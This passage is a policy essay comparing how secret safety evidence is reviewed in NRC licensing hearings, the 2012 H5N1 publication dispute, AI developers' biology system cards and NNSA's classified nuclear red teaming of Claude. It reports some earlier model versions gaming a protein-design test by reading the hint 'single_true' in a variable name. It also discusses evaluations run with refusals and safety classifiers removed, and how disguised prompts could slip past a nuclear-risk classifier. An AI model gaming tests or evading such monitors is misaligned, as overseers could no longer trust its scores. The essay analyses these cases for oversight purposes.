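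The League then asked for confidential orders that the NRC had sent to reactor operators in 2003. The orders tightened security after the attacks of September 2001 and included a revised design basis threat. Duke wanted exemptions from some security rules, and the League argued that unless it knew the standard Duke had to meet, its objections to those exemptions would rest on a "sheer guess". The board agreed and told the staff to hand over the unclassified documents. Three weeks later the commissioners reversed the decision.

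The commissioners gave their reasons in the NRC's *In the Matter of (Catawba Nuclear Station, Units 1 and 2)* (2004). They wrote that a person has a need to know only indispensable information, which excludes background and context. The staff intended to judge Duke's plan against published regulations, so the League could do the same. The commissioners also argued that accidental leaks become more likely as more people hold a secret, whatever their clearances. They told licensing boards to show "considerable deference" to the staff's view of who needs to know what. A board that overruled the staff was to release as little as possible, perhaps by removing passages from a document. The commissioners also cancelled a second order, which would have let Curran and Lyman attend a closed meeting between the staff and Duke.

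The commissioners had a fair argument on the facts. The case concerned extra security for four fuel assemblies, and the League had read the plan for them. The confidential orders were relevant to every operating reactor in the country, so a leak could have done damage far from Catawba. But the test is hard on opponents, who must show that they need a document they have never read. The NRC staff, who rule on the request first, are also not neutral, because they take part in these hearings and had opposed the League's request at Catawba.

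Still, Catawba is the better of the two examples for anyone who wants outsiders to see secret safety evidence. Two critics of a company read its confidential security plan under a protective order, and the commissioners accepted that nobody doubted the critics' trustworthiness. The arrangement worked because the company and the commission's staff both consented.

### Diablo Canyon: a review that opponents could not test

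Pacific Gas & Electric wanted to store used fuel in casks at its Diablo Canyon plant on the California coast. A local group, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, argued that the NRC first had to study how a terrorist attack on the casks would affect the surroundings. It based its argument on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to examine a decision's environmental effects before making it. An agency usually begins with a short assessment. If it finds that the effects could be significant, it must write a full environmental impact statement.

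The NRC refused to consider terrorism at all in such reviews, arguing, among other things, that a public process was the wrong place for sensitive security questions. In June 2006 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected this position. It held that secrecy could change the procedure but did not excuse the NRC from the review. The NRC could still take information from the public, even if the public could not read the results. The 2011 opinion that ended the case, *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, recounts this history.

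The Supreme Court declined to take the case. In March 2009 another appeals court, the Third Circuit, ruled the opposite way on the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey, as Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009) reported. From then on, whether the NRC had to study a possible attack depended on which court had jurisdiction over the plant.

The NRC staff published a new assessment for Diablo Canyon in August 2007. They had considered a ground assault, the impact of a large aircraft and other attacks. They judged that the casks were strong, that the fuel would not disperse easily and that the low-lying storage site would be hard for an airliner to hit. Even in the most severe attacks they thought plausible, the nearest resident would probably receive well below 5 rem of radiation, the yearly limit for an American nuclear worker. The staff concluded that the site would have no significant effect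 on the environment and did not need a full impact statement.

The staff withheld the details of the attacks and the "source term", the amount of radioactive material that each attack would release. A dose estimate depends heavily on both. Outsiders could therefore read the dose estimate but could not repeat the calculation or tell whether the staff had left out a worse attack.

Mothers for Peace described an attack in which someone sets fire to a cask, the fuel and its zirconium cladding burn, and the smoke contaminates a wide area. Because the staff's dose estimates were so low, the group suspected that the staff had not counted such a fire. It asked to read the underlying studies in a closed hearing. Curran represented the group here too, and Thomas acknowledged that she and the group's expert might already have had the necessary clearances.

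The commissioners refused. They argued that a meaningful hearing on attack scenarios would reveal classified and safeguards information about threats and defences, which they had a legal duty to protect. They thought disclosure would not help them decide whether the staff's review was reasonable, and that any benefit did not justify the risk, "even under protective order". They said they would act as a check on the staff themselves.

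The commissioners did make the staff list their sources and give the legal ground for withholding each one, and they appointed a presiding officer to check the list. They also heard the group's complaint that the assessment ignored contaminated land and illnesses that do not kill at once, such as some cancers, but rejected it in 2008 for lack of evidence. The group had little to argue about without the scenarios, and it later told the court that it had no interest in another hearing on those effects unless the NRC also considered further attacks, such as the fire.

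In February 2011 the Ninth Circuit ruled for the NRC, finding that neither the environmental law nor the Atomic Energy Act requires a closed hearing. It relied on a 1981 Supreme Court decision about a Navy site in Hawaii that could store nuclear weapons, under which an agency may have to carry out an environmental review and still keep it secret. The judges doubted the NRC's claim that hearing arguments about different attacks would be impracticable, but they accepted its secrecy argument. They noted that the staff knew about zirconium fires and had assured the commissioners that the fires did not change the result.

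The judges held only that the NRC could refuse to hold a closed hearing, not that such a hearing would have been unsafe. Mothers for Peace had not accused the NRC of breaking its own regulations or challenged the legal grounds for withholding the documents, so the court did not have to decide what an opponent who already holds a clearance is entitled to under Subpart I. It did cite the clause that requires the NRC to refuse access on security grounds.

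### What the right to object was worth

There appears to be no published count of how often opponents have obtained secret evidence in NRC hearings, and two disputes are too few to estimate a rate. In both, the NRC's staff and commissioners limited what opponents could see. At Catawba, the opponents read what the company and the staff agreed to show them, and the commissioners overruled the only independent body that wanted to show them more. At Diablo Canyon, the staff wrote the assessment and chose what to withhold, and the commissioners, who oversaw the staff, decided that no outsider should test it.

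The commissioners' worry about leaks was reasonable, because a workable plan for attacking a fuel store is dangerous in itself. But their argument about the number of readers could be used to exclude anyone, since even the most trustworthy reader adds some risk. A fair assessment would also include the chance that a reader finds a mistake. At Diablo Canyon the NRC assumed this chance was small because it trusted the staff's analysis, even though that analysis was what was in dispute. The NRC could have let one cleared expert read only the material on cask fires and report to the presiding officer, which would have answered the group's main question while adding only one reader.

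The opponents won an analysis that the NRC had refused to do. Other agencies in the western states have had to do similar analyses. InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law, records a case in which the Energy Department had to examine the effects of an attack on a high-security biology laboratory at Livermore. In the Ninth Circuit's *SDNBCC v. USDOD* (2016), the Navy had to do the same for a site in downtown San Diego. The judges accepted the agency's analysis both times. A similar right in AI law might force a developer or an institute to study a danger it would prefer to ignore. If the law were also intended to let outsiders find errors in the study, it would have to give the need-to-know decision to someone who neither wrote the study nor supervises its writers.

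It would also have to allow time for clearances, and a new rule leaves less time in hearings that the NRC announces from 3 December 2026. According to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), the NRC expects most hearings to finish within about 11 to 13.5 months and the simplest within six. A 100-day suspension for clearances, which Subpart I allows, would take about a quarter of the longer schedule and more than half of the shorter one. Opponents must also name the legal requirement behind each objection, which could be difficult when the details are in a confidential order like those in the Catawba case.

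The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, defended the rule in Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026), saying it "preserves public participation". He has some grounds for this, because opponents need no greater stake in a case than before, and hearings that once took years will start earlier. But opponents cannot expect the NRC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, to test the security analysis for them. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports an NRC notice from November under which the committee's reviews do not cover threat assessment or physical security.

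## Biological evidence: the 2012 bird flu papers and today's model evaluations

Biology has no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act. In 2011, two groups of virologists wrote up experiments that might have helped someone start a pandemic. No American law made the results secret from the moment they existed, so officials asked the scientists and their journals to leave parts out.

The experiments concerned H5N1, a bird flu virus. It had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, but it did not spread between humans. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin each altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers commonly use to study how flu spreads in people. Fouchier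 sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both studies.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent panel that advises the US government on research that others could misuse, considered whether the papers should be published. It had no legal power to stop or change a paper. In its only earlier ruling, in 2005, the board had quickly supported publishing government scientists' synthesis of the 1918 flu virus, according to *Restricted Science* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye, 2014). But in December 2011, its members voted unanimously against publishing the bird flu papers in full. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, they objected mainly because they thought the possible benefits for vaccines, treatments and the monitoring of birds did not justify the security risk. They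 also worried about accidents in laboratories that tried to repeat the work.

The board wanted the journals to print both papers without the details needed to repeat the experiments. National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance* reported that selected scientists would receive the full versions. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* records the chair's statement that the board had no intention of keeping the details from people with a legitimate need to know.

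### Why selective sharing failed

The plan required somebody to decide who qualified, check them, send them the text and hold them to secrecy. Many of the people with the strongest claim to see it were health officials in countries where H5N1 was common in birds, outside the reach of American law. Ken Berns, a geneticist on the board, later said there was no good international mechanism for passing on the details and that "no agency was willing to take it on". *One Study, Two Paths* includes his account and also describes the pressure from abroad. In February 2012 the World Health Organization held a meeting in Geneva, after which 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries signed a letter calling for full publication.

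At that meeting Fouchier and Kawaoka presented unpublished data and clarified their findings, and both then revised their papers. The US government called the board back for a closed session on 29 and 30 March. Members read the new versions, questioned the scientists and heard a classified security briefing. They voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific corrections.

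NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out both sides of the split. The majority believed that the mutations did not produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They also thought the details could help health officials watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses, and they feared that other countries would see the United States as withholding useful information. The minority concluded from the same manuscript that Fouchier's altered virus spread through the air and appeared to be as dangerous as its parent. They called the data "immediately and directly enabling" and doubted the benefits, because surveillance at the time could not detect a highly transmissible flu before it had spread.

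All 18 voting members of the board had access to the same secret briefing, but a third of them disagreed with the majority about one of the papers. The board explained the disagreement in six pages without publishing any methods. If it had published only its verdict, outsiders could not have known how uncertain the experts were or what they disagreed about.

It is hard to tell how much the failure of the sharing scheme influenced the vote. Berns thought it mattered a great deal, while the official findings rest mainly on the revised papers. Both explanations are probably true. The majority and the minority agreed that the government urgently needed a way to give sensitive findings to people with a need to know, and noted that many of the unsolved problems were legal.

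The US government accepted the board's advice in April. CIDRAP News' *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* reported that the Dutch government was still conducting its own review, since Fouchier worked under Dutch law. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

### National Security Decision Directive 189

Long-standing American policy on university research made a partial restriction like the board's awkward. In September 1985, President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189, after several years of worry that the Soviet Union was acquiring American technology. A study led by Dale Corson, president emeritus of Cornell University, had found that universities and open publication contributed little to the problem. The White House (1985) therefore declared that the products of fundamental research should stay unrestricted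 "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control of federally funded research of this kind at a university or laboratory, the government was to classify it.

The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied work in science and engineering whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share. This definition excludes proprietary research and industrial development. Agencies have to consider whether to classify the work before they award a grant, so that scientists know the terms when they start. The rule is meant to keep officials from attaching vaguer labels, such as "sensitive", to work they are unwilling to classify.

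Later administrations kept the policy. A 2010 Defense Department memo, reported by the Federation of American Scientists, repeated that classification was "the only appropriate mechanism" but allowed for restrictions in federal statutes. Critics saw weaknesses in the policy from the beginning. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, found a loophole in the directive and its accompanying memorandum. The National Academies say the newer category of controlled unclassified information has also blurred the line between open and restricted research.

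The NSABB's first recommendation was the kind of compromise that the directive discourages, and it avoided conflicting with the directive only because it was a request. Classifying the papers would have been even harder. Fouchier had already discussed his result at a conference, and most of the people who understood his experiment worked in a Dutch hospital. The sharing scheme was meant to let the board send the details to foreign health officials, and classification would have prevented that too.

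The directive matters less for AI than it first appears to. A company that tests its own model at its own expense is doing proprietary research, which the directive does not cover. The directive neither obliges the company to publish nor stops officials from asking for a partial restriction. A university group that uses a federal grant to write biology tests for AI models is more likely to be covered, and if it is, its funder should raise the question of classification before the work begins.

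### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in September 2026

Developers' current practice is close to the board's original plan. They publish conclusions and scores, withhold the dangerous details and choose which outsiders may see more. The main public record is the system card, a report on safety testing that a developer releases with a new model.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a fair amount of numerical detail. OpenAI treats Astra as "High" in biology and chemistry, a level meant for models that could give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. It bases this largely on four tests of practical laboratory knowledge, each with a warning threshold based on the performance of human experts.

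| Test | Questions | Warning threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, from the non-profit SecureBio | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, built with Gryphon Scientific | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in protocols that are not available online | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

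The result of the third test depends on how refusals are scored. Astra refused many of the questions, and it passes the threshold only if more than half of those refusals count as successes. OpenAI cautiously counted all of them as successes. A reader of the card cannot tell how many of the refused questions the model would have answered correctly, but someone with the questions and a version of Astra that does not refuse could find out in an afternoon.

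OpenAI has never published those 60 questions, and it calls the set "uncontaminated" partly for that reason, so secrecy also keeps the test valid. For the higher level, "Critical", the company asks whether a model could help an expert create a dangerous new threat or could do all the engineering without human help. It used four tests of biological design, three of them new and built on unpublished experimental data from outside scientists. Astra stayed below the threshold on all four. OpenAI used a survey of 14 outside experts to help set the thresholds for the new tests, and it admits that setting them was difficult.

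The card also describes a fault in an older design test. The model had to pick working proteins from groups of five without knowing how many in each group worked. When OpenAI examined transcripts, it found that some earlier versions of the model had inferred from the phrase "single_true" in a variable name that only one protein in each group worked. OpenAI has retired the test. Outsiders who saw only the scores would have had no reason to suspect the fault, and the variable name that revealed it would be useless to an attacker.

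SecureBio tested Astra before release. OpenAI gave it an ordinary pre-release version, a "helpful-only" version with the biology refusals removed, and two versions with safeguards. For the capability tests, OpenAI also switched off the classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous exchanges. In a test of ways to evade screening, the helpful-only version produced the first answer SecureBio had seen that earned full marks on both criteria, though SecureBio's experts doubted that the method would be efficient or reliable in practice. The card reports the score and the doubts but omits the answer, which is the kind of document that cleared reviewers would handle under a proposal for classified review. SecureBio, a private non-profit, handled this one, and the card's account of its work mentions no clearance and gives no confidentiality terms.

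Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers one model that the company released in two forms. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic treats the model as able to help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, a level it calls CB-1. In a harder judgment, Anthropic concluded that the model does not cross CB-2, the level at which it could replace the rare expertise that a well-resourced team needs to make a new weapon.

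An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agreed with that conclusion on the public evidence but considered the evidence thin. Much of it came from human experts, possibly fewer than ten, only three of whom judged the model's help with chemical weapons. The reviewers also questioned a test of designing RNA sequences. Human participants had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and one million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), which would cost about $50. The reviewers estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources, so the test may have understated what the model could do.

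They could make this criticism without seeing an RNA sequence because Anthropic had published the limits on time and tokens. Critics can find many faults in a safety case from details like these, which a developer can publish at little risk.

The reviewers' main complaint was about access. Anthropic had let outsiders examine a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 for other dangers, such as the model acting on its own, but disclosed no outside assessment for biology and chemistry. The reviewers wanted a third party to see all the non-public data, question the company and publish its own conclusions. They cited as an example a SecureBio report on one of Anthropic's Risk Reports, the company's periodic assessments of its models. That would make SecureBio a reviewer that is bound by contract but writes its own verdict.

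One card's conclusions can also depend on another's. In July, Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5 at CB-1 but not CB-2, and chose its safeguards because it judged that the model posed no greater chemical or biological risk than an earlier one, Mythos 5. Any error in the Mythos 5 assessment could therefore carry over into the decision about Opus 5.

### Who already sees the dangerous material

Private contractors have handled this material for some time. In 2025 Anthropic ran an uplift trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the other could also use Claude without its safeguards. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) notes that Anthropic hired the participants through two recruitment firms and that the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.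 The institute looked for such trials at seven developers and found only this one.

Sometimes the outside reader is one person with relevant experience. Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, a research organization, read Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse of its models before its release, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

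Far more people have had access to the models themselves. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people used those platforms to talk to the models. This doesn't mean any of them obtained dangerous help, and the models had other defences, such as their training to refuse. But requiring clearances for the few people who read a test transcript would add little security if thousands of contractors could ask the model similar questions.

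Developers also mix their reasons for withholding information. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which argues that the company's CBRN safeguards are adequate, is the redacted version of an internal document. According to its opening note, the full version has more detail on proprietary matters, on information that could help attackers, and on preliminary analyses that may change. Only the second is a security reason. Unless a developer marks which reason applies to each omission, readers cannot tell whether the missing material is dangerous or merely embarrassing to the company. At Diablo Canyon, the NRC at least had to give a legal ground for each document it withheld.

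### What STREAM asks for

McCaslin and colleagues designed their reporting standard, STREAM, partly to deal with this problem. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups, which cover the threat a test relates to, how its writers built and marked it, how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, the model's results, the human or other results used for comparison, and how the developer interpreted all of this. A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. The developer must put the information in the report itself, so readers do not have to search other papers for it.

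Most of the criteria cover harmless facts, such as the number of questions, the qualifications of the human markers and the exact version of the model. Some would reveal weaknesses in the reasoning. A developer should state what result would have changed its conclusion, whether it fixed that threshold in advance, how long its staff had to study the results before release, and whether anyone seriously disagreed about what the results meant. Reporting such disagreement would give readers of a system card something like the NSABB's account of its 12 to 6 vote.

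STREAM tells developers to leave out details that could help an attacker, such as instructions for acquiring a weapon or carrying out a critical step, or little-known facts about particular pathogens. A developer loses no marks for withholding such a detail if its report confirms that an independent party has received that specific detail and includes the party's statement about it. The report must also include at least one sample question and answer, with passages blacked out where necessary.

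This is better than a general assurance that experts have looked at the evidence, because the report names who has read each omitted part. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge, however, that STREAM grades the quality of the report, so a poor test that the developer describes fully can score well. The independent party could likewise confirm that the hidden questions match their description without assessing whether they measure anything useful. The first version of the standard also covers only question-based tests and was not designed to be sufficient for red teaming or uplift trials, which produce some of the most hazardous records.

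*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each report gave some details that the others lacked. This suggests that at least some of what each company left out was not too dangerous to publish, since a competitor had published similar details.

### Does biology suit classification?

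There are two main arguments that it does not. The first is that virologists work in universities, hospitals and companies all over the world, while nuclear weapon designers work mainly for governments. The H5N1 dispute involved a Dutch hospital, an American university and health officials from many countries. OpenAI needed dozens of scientists with doctorates just to set the human comparison scores for its laboratory tests. A rule that admitted only people with American clearances would exclude most foreign specialists and delay the rest.

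The second argument is that most of the dangerous knowledge is already public. Journals have printed it for decades, and officials cannot classify a textbook that is on sale. For one test in OpenAI's card, the test's writers planted errors in commonly published protocols, so the correct versions are in any good library. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye question whether restricting published data is the right way to control dangerous biology.

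This second argument is weaker for AI tests than for the literature as a whole. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* explains that SecureBio's virology questions are meant to have answers that nobody can find online. Many of them depend on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that scientists learn at the bench and seldom write down. The answer key therefore records knowledge that was previously hard to find. If amateurs fail mostly for lack of hands-on practice, a written key will not help them much, but whether they do is unsettled. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. If they are right, the keys need more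 protection than they would if tacit knowledge were a strong barrier.

A more direct reply to the claim that the knowledge is already public is that a model can collect facts from hundreds of papers, discard the wrong ones and arrange the rest into a plan that appears in none of them. The government made a similar argument in the *Progressive* case, and the executive order on classification allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if the combination reveals something that the items do not reveal separately.

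The evidence that models can do this is fairly good. Anthropic has reported that its models cover a wider range of biology subfields than human experts can easily match. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's findings on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, mentions "significant cross-domain synthesis capability" and advice that saves even experts substantial time. SecureBio asked Astra to rebuild biological AI models from published papers alone, and the helpful-only version reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for its predecessor. Inventing something new seems harder. The same version fell well short of OpenAI's thresholds on most of the design tests, although those thresholds are provisional.

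A developer should not publish a correct and complete answer merely because every sentence in it has a public source. The NSABB took a similar position in 2012, when even the majority that voted to publish Fouchier's paper said he should not add information that would let someone build a virus both highly lethal and transmissible through the air between mammals.

But the reply supports restricting the answer much more than it supports requiring clearances for the readers. The compilation rule, like the rest of the order, does not cover a company's own test file. Locking up a transcript also gives limited protection while the model that wrote it is in use, because an attacker who gets past the safeguards can ask for the plan again. And an answer that combines virology, chemistry and engineering may need a specialist in each field to check it. The more fields an answer covers, the harder it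 is to find all the reviewers among people who hold clearances.

Clearances are better justified when a reviewer needs facts that are already secret. A reviewer judging whether an answer would help a hostile state might need to know what that state can do, and some of this information comes from intelligence agencies. The NSABB members received their classified briefing for a similar purpose, although the papers they were judging remained unclassified. The US government's 2024 plan for classified biological evaluations of AI models could help in the same way. A small cleared group could compare a model's answers with the intelligence, while virologists without clearances checked the answer key and the marking.

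## Testing Claude for nuclear risk in a Top Secret environment

The facts a reviewer needs to check a model's answers about nuclear weapons are already classified. If a developer asks its model how to design a warhead, it needs specialists with security clearances to grade the answer, and they are not allowed to explain their grades to anyone without a clearance.

Anthropic has written that the sensitivity of nuclear information makes nuclear risks hard to evaluate for "a private company acting alone". OpenAI has stated in system cards that its nuclear tests use no classified information or Restricted Data. Such tests can show how well a model knows the open literature, but they are unreliable for anything beyond it. If the literature contains a mistake, a model that repeats it will score well, and one that has worked out the correct answer will be marked wrong.

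Specialists at the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) know the right answers to questions about nuclear risk, but the most capable language models belong to private companies. NNSA began testing Anthropic's Claude models in April 2024. Anthropic describes itself as the first frontier developer to work with NNSA and the national laboratories in this way.

### The pilot

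The tests became public in November 2024, when Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reported that NNSA had begun by trying to make Claude 3 Sonnet reveal information that could help someone build a nuclear weapon. The pilot was to run until February 2025 and include the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed the pilot was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. It had prepared Claude for government use through its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, but Axios did not report whose classified system NNSA used.

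The tests had to run on a classified system because the questions can be as sensitive as the answers. A weapons specialist who asks a precise question reveals which details matter. If the question went to Anthropic's ordinary servers, the company would hold classified information on machines the government had not approved for it. On a classified system, NNSA can keep both the questions and the answers. Anthropic says NNSA staff did the red teaming. Neither the company nor Axios mentions any Anthropic employee with a clearance to read the transcripts.

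Anthropic did not disclose what the pilot found, but it told Axios that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organizations so that they could run their own tests. NNSA is known to have given the company a list of warning signs and some example prompts, and to have later checked the tool that Anthropic built using them.

### From secret findings to a list of warning signs

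After a year of testing, NNSA and Anthropic began developing a safeguard. NNSA drew on its red teaming to write a list of "nuclear risk indicators", signs that distinguish possible weapons work from ordinary conversations about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level it could share with Anthropic's team.

Officials might be able to turn a classified finding into advice they can share. Suppose a red team discovers that a model gives the correct size of a warhead part. The size is classified, and the fact that the model got it right may be too. Officials might still be able to tell the developer to look closely at any user who asks for the dimensions of a part that no power station contains. The developer can act on that advice without learning the size, or even whether its model got it right.

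Any list of warning signs reveals something about what worries the specialists, so officials must leave out signs that would point to a secret. If the government is hiding the existence of a certain route to a weapon, officials cannot share any indicator that describes it. A tool built from the list may then be weakest against the routes that the government most wants to hide, and the developer would have no way of knowing. Officials could compensate with broader indicators, but those would wrongly flag more students and reactor engineers.

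Anthropic's policy and safeguards staff turned the list into a classifier that sorts nuclear conversations into harmful and harmless, which the company announced in August 2025. Anthropic also planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, and a spokesperson told FedScoop, a news site on government technology, that other companies could easily adopt the tool. The method's advantage over clearances is that a few cleared specialists write one list, which engineers at many companies can then use without a background investigation.

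### What the 96% figure means

NNSA could not release classified material, and Anthropic did not want to hand over its users' conversations, so they used synthetic prompts, which are artificial examples written for the test. Anthropic started from NNSA's example prompts and generated many more, some harmful and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put the total at more than 300. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic then made improvements and repeated the process.

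In this preliminary test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms. It labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reported that the classifier labelled the other 5.2% of the harmful conversations as benign.

These percentages also imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful. There were no false alarms, so every mistake was a harmful prompt that the classifier missed, and those mistakes were 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the harmful ones. If there were exactly 300 prompts, about 220 were harmful and 80 harmless, and the classifier missed 11 or 12. A program that labelled every prompt harmful would have been about 73% accurate, so the detection rate and the false-alarm rate are more informative than the overall accuracy of 96%.

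A perfect record on 80 harmless prompts is also limited evidence, since by the statistical rule of three the true false-alarm rate could still be almost 4%. That rate would matter a great deal in practice because, unlike in the test set, almost everyone who discusses nuclear subjects with a chatbot has an innocent reason.

If 20 of 100,000 conversations on nuclear subjects were harmful, a classifier with the reported detection rate would catch 19 of them. If it also flagged 1% of the harmless conversations, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms. Fewer than one in 50 flagged conversations would then be harmful, and someone would have to pick those out from the rest. The published test was too small to rule out a false-alarm rate of 1%.

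It is also unclear how independent the test was of the classifier's development. According to Axios, Anthropic used synthetic prompts both to train the classifier and to test it. If Anthropic reused prompts from training or improving the classifier in the test, the scores would be too high. Anthropic did not say in its announcement whether it set aside separate prompts for the final measurement.

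The test also did not measure how well the classifier handles deception. Anthropic described the synthetic prompts as clear examples of harmful and harmless exchanges. A spy or a careful amateur would try to hide their intent, perhaps by posing as a reactor engineer or spreading questions over many conversations. NNSA could investigate this without revealing secrets by running its own classified prompts through a copy of the classifier on its own system and telling Anthropic only the score. Anthropic's account does not mention such a test.

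### The classifier on real conversations

Anthropic was already running the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic as an experiment when it announced the work. The company found real conversations more complex and surprising than the test prompts. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about those events. Anthropic corrected these mistakes with a second tool that summarizes several flagged conversations together, which provided enough context to identify them as harmless discussion of current affairs.

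Anthropic also had some evidence that the classifier could catch deliberate misuse. Its red team was running routine tests on Claude with harmful prompts, unaware that the classifier was in place, and the classifier flagged the prompts. This is better evidence than an announced test would give, because the testers could not adapt their prompts to the classifier. But their prompts were meant to look concerning, so the result does not show how well the classifier would catch someone trying to look innocent.

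Anthropic concluded that the classifier performed well on real traffic, but published no detection or false-alarm rate for that traffic. A detection rate would be hard to obtain because the company can count the harmful conversations that the classifier flags, but not the ones it misses. It could estimate the rate by having NNSA write disguised prompts, slipping them into ordinary traffic at intervals, and counting how many the classifier flags.

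### Is there a real danger to test for?

One reason to doubt the value of the exercise is that Claude, as far as anyone has said, was not trained on classified weapon designs. If NNSA's specialists failed to get secrets out of it, they may have shown only that it had never been given any. A nuclear weapon also requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and getting this material is usually the main obstacle to building one. A chatbot can't supply it, and a government that has it probably employs its own physicists.

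The *Progressive* case is the best answer to the point about training data. Howard Morland alarmed the government without any access to classified files, and a model is trained on far more text than he had read. The point about material is stronger, but it does not apply to everything NNSA looks for. Wendin Smith, a senior NNSA official, told Axios that the tests concerned "nuclear or radiological risks". A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, so its maker does not need plutonium or enriched uranium. Better information could also save time on a nuclear weapon for a country that already has the material, which was Judge Warren's concern in 1979.

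These replies justify testing as a precaution. They don't establish that Claude has ever given anyone meaningful help towards building a bomb. Neither does the existence of a classifier, since a cautious company might build one even if the tests had found nothing. The results for the two models in the pilot would in any case be a poor guide to Anthropic's current models, which are much more capable.

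### Judging a result that nobody outside can see

The secrecy of the results is a more serious difficulty, since outsiders cannot tell whether the pilot found a grave danger, a slight one or none. Anthropic publishes much more about biological risks. The contents list of its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 shows about a dozen pages on them and less than one on radiological and nuclear risks. Outside critics could find fault with Anthropic's test of RNA design because the company had published how much time and computing power it allowed. They cannot criticize the nuclear tests in the same way without knowing how NNSA ran them.

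Defenders of the arrangement can reply that outsiders have less need to check NNSA's work. Its specialists know more about nuclear weapons than any reviewer the company could hire, and preventing their spread is part of the specialists' job. They also have no obvious reason to be lenient with Claude. These are good reasons to trust NNSA's testing more than a company's own.

NNSA, however, has not given the public a verdict on any model. Nearly everything known about the tests comes from Anthropic. In a statement to Axios, Smith explained why NNSA was well placed to run them but did not say what they had shown. The Energy Department also uses Claude as well as testing it. By early 2026 Claude was available throughout the Livermore weapons laboratory, which has nearly 10,000 staff, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). There is no sign that this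 made the testers lenient, but outsiders could not tell if it had.

NNSA could publish a good deal about its tests without helping anyone build a weapon. It could name the versions of the model it tested, say whether their safeguards were on, and give the number of specialists and the hours they spent. It could also report whether the danger had grown since the previous model and whether its specialists disagreed. The drawback is that calling one model more dangerous than another would give attackers a hint about which to try. Still, a short verdict on a chatbot seems no more dangerous than the figures Congress published in 1990 on the share of American warheads that lacked each safety feature.

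### Did the testing continue through 2026?

When Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025, it was still working with NNSA on evaluations, six months after the pilot was due to end. There is less evidence about whether that work continued. Anthropic listed the classifier among "past projects" when it announced a further partnership with the Energy Department, on a research programme called the Genesis Mission, but that may mean only that it had finished building the classifier.

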